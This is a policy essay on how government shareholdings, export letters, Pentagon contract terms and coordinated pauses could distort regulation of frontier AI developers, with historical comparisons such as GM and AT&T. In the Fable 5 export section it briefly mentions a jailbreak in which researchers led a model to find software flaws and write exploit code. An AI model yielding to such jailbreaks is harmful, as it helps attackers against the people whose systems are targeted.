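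*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests ways to let people object to or halt work in a government project. Congress would give an expert board legal power to stop the project from training new models or expanding its AI systems' permissions. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone on the technical teams could object anonymously through a representative. These powers would cover internal use, but they would work against a president only if the people operating the system put the law ahead of the president's orders.

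Forethought's proposed international project would give more people outside the host country a way to refuse, by splitting the encrypted model files among the founding countries and giving their leaders access to kill switches in the data centres. But half of those data centres would be in the United States, and a model's files generally have to be decrypted for the model to run. If American forces seized the data centres while the model was running, the other countries would depend on kill switches that those forces might already have disabled.

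The private company is therefore easier to restrain in one important respect, because a stronger government still exists outside it. That helps only if the government knows about the model and is willing to act. A government that owned half of the company, or relied on its AI to run the army, would have less reason to intervene, so R Street's case for separation is stronger here than in ordinary markets. The general laws R Street favors would have to cover internal use as well as public releases, or officials might learn of the company's lead too late. An independent board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would give someone outside the company the power to stop internal use. R Street, which also objects to licensing and extensive reviews, might well oppose such a board.

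## Does owning part of a company weaken its regulator?

A government that owns shares in an AI developer loses money when it delays the developer's models. Kalash (2026) warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that such a government may become less willing to investigate the company or challenge anti-competitive conduct, and that giving up a small stake may cost the company less than strict regulation. The government's reluctance depends on the size of its stake, how much a decision would change the company's value, and whether the decision-makers care about the shares.

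### When the shares change a decision

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to block a new model. (No US agency yet has clear legal power to do this on safety grounds, but in June officials kept two developers' models from the general public by other means.) Let B be the expected harm that blocking would prevent. Let C be what blocking would cost society, including the users who have to wait and the shareholders who lose money. An impartial regulator blocks the model when B is greater than C. A regulator that also minds the government's shareholding blocks it only when

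B > C + k·s·ΔV

Here, s is the fraction of the company that the government owns, and ΔV is how much blocking the model would reduce the company's value. The last factor, k, runs from 0 for an official who ignores the shares to 1 for an official who counts every dollar the government loses on them. The extra term creates a bias because C already includes the shareholders' losses, so the government's part of them is counted twice.

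At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 10% fall would cost its shareholders $85.2 billion. The extra harm that a model would have to threaten before the regulator blocked it would then be:

| Government's stake | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.43 billion | $2.13 billion | $4.26 billion |
| 50% | $4.26 billion | $21.3 billion | $42.6 billion |

Suppose experts estimate a 1.2% chance that the model will help someone cause $1 trillion of damage, so B is $12 billion, and that C is $10 billion. An impartial regulator would block the model. A regulator with a 5% stake would allow it if k were above about 0.47, meaning that the regulator cared about the shares roughly half as much as possible. With the 50% stake that Senator Sanders wants, a k of 0.05 would be enough. If the chance of disaster were 10%, B would be $100 billion and neither stake would change the decision.

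A 5% stake therefore matters only in close cases. These may be common with AI, because nobody can measure a 1.2% chance of catastrophe. An official who wanted to clear this model would only have to argue, without mentioning the shares, that the chance was really 0.9%.

A 10% fall in the company's value is also a lot for a short delay. If the fall were 1%, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large. Shareholders also have some reason to want caution, since a disaster could hurt the company more than a delay would. But they can lose no more than their shares are worth, and the damage to everyone else could exceed that.

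The same bias can make a regulator too strict with the company's competitors. If blocking a rival's model would raise the value of the government's stake, the regulator has an extra reason to block it.

### The government already taxes profits

Defenders of public stakes can point out that the federal government already loses money whenever it restrains a profitable company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. If a company's value reflects the after-tax profits that investors expect, each $79 of value comes with $21 of expected federal tax. An $85.2 billion fall in OpenAI's value would then cost the Treasury about $22.6 billion in future tax, assuming OpenAI eventually pays the full rate. That is more than five times the $4.26 billion the government would lose on a 5% stake. If the prospect of losing that much tax doesn't stop officials from regulating profitable companies, another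 $4.26 billion shouldn't make much difference. A 50% stake would make a difference, because the government would lose nearly twice as much on its shares as in tax.

This is a good reply, but the government taxes every company and would own shares in only some. Suppose the delay sends OpenAI's customers to Google and Anthropic, and those two companies earn 80% of the profits OpenAI loses. They pay tax too, so the Treasury's loss drops from $22.6 billion to about $4.5 billion. The government still loses the full $4.26 billion on its OpenAI shares, so even a 5% stake would roughly double its financial interest in protecting OpenAI.

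If every leading developer gave the government a 5% stake, as OpenAI suggested, gains on the other stakes would offset much of this loss. But the government would still have a financial reason to protect the whole group from newcomers.

Shares are also easier to notice than taxes, because anyone can look up the price of a listed share, while one company's tax payments go into general revenue. Calcalist reported that after the chip designer Nvidia invested in Intel, Trump posted an AI-generated image of himself looking at a chart of Intel's stock and the 50% rise in the value of the government's stake. Presidents don't usually publicize a single company's tax payments. So k is probably higher for shares than for taxes, at least for elected officials, though nobody has measured it.

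### What officials have done with the Intel stake

The Intel deal of August 2025 shows how an administration behaves as a part-owner. The government paid for its shares with $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded the company. The stake is formally passive. According to Intel, the government has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government did not intend to meddle in Intel's business (Fortune, 2025).

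Intel's consent is in dispute. Trump had called on its chief executive to resign earlier that month, and a shareholder alleges in a lawsuit that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants (Stan 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). A judge will hear the case on December 10.

The deal that made the government a shareholder in Intel also removed a means of holding the company to its promises. The government had earlier paid Intel $2.2 billion in grants, with the right to claim money back and to share in some profits, and the deal cancelled both rights. Shares can replace the claim on profits but not the clawback, which typically lets a government recover its money when a company breaks its commitments.

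Officials have since promoted the company. Lutnick called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they next needed chips, according to a New York Times story discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Such a call would be hard to treat as ordinary sales advice, because Lutnick's department also licenses exports and conducts investigations that can lead to tariffs. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reported at the time of the deal that some analysts wondered whether companies hoping to please Trump would order more chips from Intel.

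None of this shows that officials relaxed a safety rule for Intel. Nobody needs the government's permission to release a new processor, so the case doesn't show whether a government that owns shares in a company would hesitate to refuse it permission. Officials could easily promote an AI company as they promoted Intel. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, suspects that Sam Altman hopes a stake would make the government OpenAI's "chief salesperson". The Commerce Department, which negotiated the Intel deal, also houses CAISI. If it took charge of an OpenAI stake, one cabinet secretary would be responsible for both promoting the company's shares and testing its models.

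The administration has put few protections against this in place. Laura Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official who favours some government stakes, complains that safeguards against conflicts of interest and political patronage are missing. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026), she also argues that the laws behind many of the deals may not allow the government to become a shareholder.

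### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

During the financial crisis, the government came to own about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors (GM), along with parts of several large banks. The Treasury limited its influence by buying preferred shares without ordinary voting rights in most banks, and by saying it would vote at GM only on core matters, such as choosing directors. It sold its last AIG shares in 2012 and its last GM shares in 2013, losing roughly $10 billion on GM.

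Those stakes were much larger than 5%, but officials always meant to sell them, so the conflict of interest was temporary. No sale of the Intel stake is in sight. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks government stakes at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks officials are giving very little thought to how they will exit such investments. An AI fund that paid citizens a yearly dividend would have to keep its shares for decades.

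GM also provides a rare test of whether government ownership makes a safety regulator more lenient. Some of its cars had faulty ignition switches that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. In 2010, while the government was GM's largest shareholder, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told a congressman that it had "insufficient evidence" to open an investigation into the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the affected cars. Around the same time, the agency imposed its largest-ever fine on Toyota and demanded a recall of some 9 million vehicles over sudden acceleration. The opinion article *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (The Fiscal Times, 2014) emphasized this contrast.

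The accusation looks weaker given the timing. Reason's *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think* reports that the agency knew of possible airbag problems as early as 2007, when the government owned no GM shares, and did not open a formal investigation then either. The agency had also received more than 3,000 reports about Toyota, compared with 204 complaints about the GM cars by 2011. Its acting head testified that GM never disclosed that the switches were causing the airbag failures.

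The agency's methods were also a known problem. Scovel (2014), in *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*, told senators that by the time of the scandal, the Transportation Department's inspector general had issued three audits since 2002 recommending better ways to spot defects. An agency with weak methods and incomplete information could have missed the defect whoever owned GM. Government ownership may still have made officials more reluctant to act in 2010, but the record doesn't show that it did.

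Ownership can damage trust in a regulator even if it doesn't change any decision. In a Rasmussen poll reported in The Truth About Cars' *Poll*, 48% of Americans said the government's stakes in GM and Chrysler gave it a conflict of interest in regulating other carmakers, but only 25% thought officials were criticising Toyota to help GM. If the government owned part of OpenAI and blocked a model from Anthropic, many people would suspect favouritism even if the model was dangerous.

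Leniency towards an AI developer might be harder to detect than leniency towards a carmaker. Faulty cars produce crashes and complaints that journalists and lawyers can count. When a regulator clears an unreleased model, only the developer and the testers may have seen the evidence. The government's GM shares and GM's safety regulator were also in separate departments, the Treasury and Transportation. An AI stake managed by the Commerce Department would lack that separation.

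### Do regulators go easier on state-owned firms?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how American regulators treat public and private facilities that do the same work. It covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

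Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to be out of compliance. When they broke the rules, they were 20% less likely to pay a fine, but only 1% less likely to receive any punitive sanction. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones, and were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement when they broke the rules. The enforcement gaps all favour public facilities, though some are small.

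Profit probably explains little of this leniency. A city usually owns its own water utility, while a state or federal agency enforces the rules and gets none of the utility's income, so the agency's s in the model is zero. Konisky and Teodoro suggest that regulators may depend on public facilities for critical services, or see those facilities' managers as fellow public servants. Regulators also expect public bodies to be better at overturning penalties on appeal.

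Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson found more mixed results when they studied 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act in six states between 1997 and 2016. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their results. Regulators took action against municipal sewage plants more often than against private facilities, though the municipal plants also broke discharge limits more often. Regulators gave less attention to other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, than to private ones. After an enforcement action, government-owned facilities committed fewer violations, while private ones showed no significant change. Public ownership might therefore make a company more responsive to its regulator, contrary to the usual worry.

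Australia's electricity networks are a closer example of a government that wants money from the companies it owns. *Ownership, regulation, and financial disparity* (Mountain, 2019) compared 225 local distributors in Australia, Britain, New Zealand, Norway and Ontario. After allowing for size and density, it found that Australian regulators let state-owned distributors collect 26% more revenue than private ones, on assets valued 46% higher. It found no such gap in the other countries.

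Mountain's explanation, which the article calls a working hypothesis, starts with borrowing costs. Regulators let every distributor charge customers as if it borrowed at private rates, but state governments could borrow more cheaply and keep the difference. From 2009 to 2014, New South Wales collected an extra A$5.2 billion from this gap and from taxes and loan fees. The state earned more when its distributors built more. New South Wales and Queensland also tightened their network planning standards in 2005, which justified more building, although the supply was already reliable enough. They relaxed the standards in 2012.

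In this account, the owners changed the rules that the regulators applied, so the regulators did not have to do anyone a favour. A president whose administration owned part of OpenAI could do the same by narrowing the list of risks that CAISI tests for, and the testers could then do their work honestly without testing for the risks that had been removed. The Australian case also gives the tax argument some support, since part of the money that tempted New South Wales was tax on its distributors' profits.

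Governments owned all or a controlling share of each of these facilities. Europe's former telephone monopolies are a better comparison for a minority stake, because many governments sold some of their shares and kept the rest. Where the state still owned a substantial share, rivals paid more to connect to the former monopoly's network. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

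In 2007, when the German state owned about a third of Deutsche Telekom, a new German law largely exempted "new markets" from regulation, which mainly protected the company's new high-speed network. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the law improperly restricted the regulator's discretion. R Street, which campaigns against government stakes in companies, blames the state's shareholding for Germany's slow broadband, but there can be other causes.

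The telecoms evidence is the most worrying for AI because it involves partly state-owned companies competing with private rivals. However, it mostly concerns prices and access. No study in this group measured whether governments were slower to stop a dangerous product before release when they owned part of the company making it.

A stake could also give a government a way to be stricter. In 2015, France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its holding in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, then used its votes to defeat a proposal from the company's board and get double voting rights for itself. A government with shares in an AI developer could instead use its votes to demand a safer release.

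### Capture without shares

A government that turned down OpenAI's shares could still become reluctant to regulate the company. In the model, any harm that regulation would do to the officials deciding on it can replace k·s·ΔV.

A share of revenue is the most direct substitute for owning part of a company. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* notes that Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government a percentage of their sales of certain AI chips in China. They accepted a rate of 15% in August 2025, so $10 billion of approved sales would bring in $1.5 billion. The Commerce Department is supposed to refuse export licences that would endanger national security, but each refusal now costs the government money. This could bias a decision more than a small shareholding would, because the payment depends on the sale that officials are judging.

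Depending on a supplier works in a similar way to owning part of it. If an army plans its operations with one developer's model, a regulator that blocks the next version also denies the army an upgrade. The generals will object, and they may have more influence with the president than the regulator does. Konisky and Teodoro's point about critical services would apply here even if the government owned no part of the developer.

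Government staff who hope to work for a company may also treat it gently. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Yet Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. How AI testers behave may depend on whether developers hire them for their skill at finding models' flaws, which would reward rigour, or for political access, which might reward leniency.

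There is still little research on capture in AI policy itself. The most direct study is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

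None of these channels requires the government to own shares. The interviews are evidence of what informed people fear, but they don't measure how often capture has happened or how much it has changed any rule. Taking advice from industry isn't in itself capture. Developers know their models best, and a regulator that refused to talk to them would make worse decisions.

Control of information may matter more than a small stake. In the earlier example, a 1.2% chance of $1 trillion in damage put B at $12 billion. If the regulator relied on the developer's tests, and those tests understated the chance as 0.5%, it would estimate B at $5 billion. That $7 billion error is larger than the $4.26 billion effect of a 5% stake, and it would mislead even an official who didn't care about the shares.

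## Can private terms punish some developers and favour others?

Officials can treat a developer better or worse than its rivals without owning shares in it. They can use discretion, which is the power to decide one company's case without a general rule that makes them decide similar cases the same way. In 2026 the Trump administration used it against Anthropic twice, first through the Pentagon and then through the Commerce Department.

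### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems could use it. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that fast, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

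The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence for something its competitors can still do without one. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chip technology to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this case as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

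The letter fit poorly with the law that Commerce cited. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, examines the two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national and identified no such use. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

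A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The rules on foreigners inside the United States cover the "release" of technology to them, but a Fable user only sends questions and gets answers, without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is probably that someone could use a huge number of the model's answers to train a copycat, which is called distillation. But the same rules exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code. Lawfare, however, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A legal technology company sued on June 23, but Commerce dropped the controls a week later, so the courts probably had little reason to settle the question.

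Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule against models with narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block dangerous models, but wanted Congress to create that power through a transparent process.

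Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tried on the same tasks could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. These are the company's own tests, but officials could easily have repeated them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked for the controls to be lifted, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

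Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the directive in Congress in July. Members asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licences, but Kessler said this kind of letter did not need their approval. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

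The best defence of such a letter is that officials may need to act quickly. If a public model really could help someone shut down a power grid, they could not wait for four departments to agree, and they might reasonably act first and check the evidence afterwards. But the jailbreak turned out to reveal little, so this defence justifies the first few days better than all 18.

### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

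On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. It said it would set aside a large amount of compute for government testing and research, and show officials its reports on hackers before publishing them. The law firm Steptoe describes several of these promises as conditions of Fable's return. Anthropic describes them as a mix of existing work and new proposals of its own. Both descriptions could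 be true, since a company has good reason to volunteer commitments when its best product is offline.

Most of these promises probably make the public safer. But the two sides negotiated them privately, after the government had removed the developer's main alternative to a deal. The promises may also affect companies that took no part in the talks. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June 2 executive order, which the order describes as voluntary. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the same hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters. House members had already asked Lutnick which criteria the department used, who decided, and whether any other developer had received such a letter, according to a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

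### The Pentagon and permitted uses

The Pentagon dispute began as an ordinary contract disagreement. In July 2025, Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million, whose terms forbade using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had already given the company top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to every Pentagon AI contract.

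Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that surveillance law predates AI that can analyse data on millions of people. The Pentagon answered that the law and elected leaders already limit what soldiers may do, and that a supplier should have no veto over what they allow. Both sides have a serious argument. A private company would be setting part of military policy if it could add any limit it liked, but if it could add none, the only limits would be laws that the government's own lawyers interpret in secret.

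Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to run its payroll. The formal supply chain risk label followed on March 3, the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*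 (2026). The next day, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the label emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
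| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a system so that it denies a function |
| Why officials acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Label unlawful | Label upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale rested on a four-page memorandum. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the company showed that it cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The remaining rationale was "trust", which officials said Anthropic had lost partly through its statements to the press. Lin ruled in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that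 the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' unrelated business with the company. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from another supplier.

The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that motive did not matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceptive sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear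 the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from buying Claude for non-military work.

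The appeals ruling raises the risk for any developer that refuses a Pentagon term. The developer could already lose the contract, and now it could also receive a label that shuts its products out of other contractors' work for the military. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the law could be used to coerce suppliers. Anthropic could afford to refuse, and still sold shares to the public in November. A small developer that earned most of its money from defence contractors would probably have signed.

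### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The two companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

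If a model finds a way to break a widely used encryption method, anyone who learns of it can read the traffic until millions of machines have switched to something better, and some can save encrypted messages now to read later. A public rule that described the weakness in order to restrict research on it would help attackers find it, so a private request may be the most sensible first step.

The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. If only its staff and a few researchers know about a weakness, the agency can use it for spying, which gives it a reason to keep the weakness secret for longer than defence requires. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will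 stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

On December 5, the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards so their models would not help develop new attacks. No public evidence shows that the NSA threatened either company. But both had seen in June what the government could do within 90 minutes, so neither could treat a security agency's request as just a suggestion.

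### Favours to those inside

The same discretion can help a company, because the June order gives officials a say in which "trusted partners" get a new model early. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that by early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through Anthropic's own programme. After the directive, Anthropic needed the government's approval to restore these firms' access, and the government also approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

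Suppose two companies sell software that protects hospitals from hackers. One gets a model like Mythos a month early and uses it to find and fix flaws in its product. The other has to wait, and its customers notice. There may be a good reason for the choice, since someone has to go first and a leak could be disastrous. But the government has published no criteria for choosing partners, so the excluded company can't tell whether officials considered it a security risk or simply didn't know anyone there. A company hoping to be chosen next time will also hesitate to criticise the officials who decide.

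OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI gained from its rival's exclusion, but that doesn't show that officials acted to help it. The Pentagon was asking every supplier to allow all lawful uses, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never objected. Competition between developers usually protects their customers, but here it also meant that any developer holding out for limits on surveillance could lose business to a rival.

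A rule can favour large companies even if it treats everyone alike. Suppose a testing agreement costs $20 million a year in staff, compute and security. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $30 billion a year, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Many smaller developers would be unable to meet several of the promises Anthropic made in June, such as round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports and a compute allocation for the government, if they became the norm. When Fable went offline, Anthropic could send its customers to an older model. A developer with only one product would have lost all its sales for 18 days, about 5% of a year's revenue. Regulators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as they would under plans that apply only above a set amount of compute.

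David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic may well benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford. But in 2026 officials blacklisted the company and took its best product off the market, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they serve it. Their conduct also doesn't fit well with a plan to entrench the leading developers as a group, because Anthropic is one of them and OpenAI had to delay its own release two weeks later. Judge Lin found that officials intended to punish a critic, but neither ruling found that they meant to secure a market for anyone else.

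### When developers agree to slow down

Developers sometimes say they would delay a dangerous model if their competitors did too. Suppose two developers each expect to earn $10 billion next quarter from their current models. Launching a new model costs $3 billion. If only one launches, it takes $5 billion of sales from the other.

| | B delays | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A: $10 billion, B: $10 billion | A: $5 billion, B: $12 billion |
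| **A launches** | A: $12 billion, B: $5 billion | A: $7 billion, B: $7 billion |

A and B each earn more by launching, whatever the other does. So both launch and earn $7 billion, although both would have earned $10 billion by waiting. An agreement to wait fixes this. If the new models are dangerous, the agreement also protects the public.

However, the profits in the table would be the same if the new models were perfectly safe. Customers would then wait longer for a better product for no good reason, while the developers saved $3 billion each. An outsider therefore can't infer that the developers are worried about safety just because they are eager to sign.

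This is why courts applying competition law are suspicious of such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit what they sell, whatever their reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that the law does not allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme, officially meant to make the air cleaner, to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled.

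Much of what AI developers might do together needs no special legal relief. A single company can delay its own model. Several can jointly ask Congress for a law that delays everyone's, and they can usually share security information or write technical standards, such as the scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The main legal risk comes from private promises about when to train or release models. A promise to wait until a model passes a safety test would be easier to defend than a promise to wait six months, though a court might reject both.

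The Justice Department can reduce this risk by stating that it doesn't intend to sue over a proposed agreement. Customers and excluded competitors could still sue for triple damages, so a firm guarantee would need a statute. A request from an agency gives little protection by itself. If OpenAI and Anthropic had promised each other to stop cryptography research, they could not have relied on the NSA's request as permission. Relief also gives officials another favour to grant or refuse. An attorney general who could approve one group's pause and reject another's would have much the same power as the officials who choose trusted partners.

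Whether a pause protects the leaders' market share depends largely on whom it binds. In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. If only the leading American developers paused for three months and everyone else kept their pace, the leaders would lose almost all their advantage, though some followers train on the leaders' outputs and might slow down too. The leaders would therefore have a strong reason to ask the government to bind everyone, and they could truthfully say that a pause with exceptions would not keep anyone safe.

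The government could restrict every developer in one of two ways. It could forbid any model above a certain level of dangerous capability, which would let smaller developers catch up to that level. Or it could forbid new large training runs altogether, which would keep each developer roughly where it was when the pause began. The second rule is much better for whichever developer is ahead, but it is also simpler to enforce, because chips are easier to count than danger is to measure.

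### AT&T's promise of 1913

The Kingsbury Commitment is a warning about deals of this kind. In the early 1900s the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) bought up independent telephone companies and refused to connect many of the others to its long-distance lines. By 1913 the Justice Department had sued AT&T, and some officials wanted the government to take over the telephone network. That December, Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the attorney general with an offer, and the government accepted.

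AT&T promised to sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union and to stop buying competing telephone companies. It also promised to let independents use its long-distance lines if they met its technical standards and callers paid an extra fee. In return, AT&T kept its local and long-distance networks and its equipment maker, under a deal that Congress did not vote on.

The independents benefited because their customers could now call distant cities, and each promise sounded good for competition. But AT&T did not have to connect its local exchanges to those of a competitor in the same town. Once the independents could rent AT&T's long-distance lines, they also had less reason to build their own, and they survived partly as customers of the company they had been competing with.

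The ban on buying competitors also weakened. Within a few years, the Justice Department was allowing AT&T to buy an independent company's telephones if it sold a similar number elsewhere. Suppose AT&T and an independent both served two towns. AT&T could buy the independent's exchange in one town and sell its own exchange in the other. Its national share would not change, but each town would have one telephone company instead of two. Many customers welcomed this because they no longer needed two telephones to reach all their neighbours.

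In 1921, Congress allowed telephone companies to merge with federal regulators' approval, and the regulators approved almost all of AT&T's requests. The company's share of American telephones rose from somewhat over half in 1913 to about four-fifths by the mid-1930s. The 1921 law probably explains much of that rise, and without the commitment AT&T might have bought its rivals sooner. So the commitment did not create the monopoly by itself, but it ended the immediate threat of a break-up, and the government did not break up the company until 1984.

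A modern version of AT&T's 1913 deal might let leading AI developers coordinate a pause if they promised smaller companies paid access to their models. The smaller companies would get better products to build on, but fewer would train their own models. The main difference from 1913 is that smaller companies can use open-weight models instead, whereas independent telephone companies could not copy AT&T's long-distance network. A pause that also stopped developers from publishing new open-weight models would remove much of that difference.

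## Would the promises hold as power shifts?

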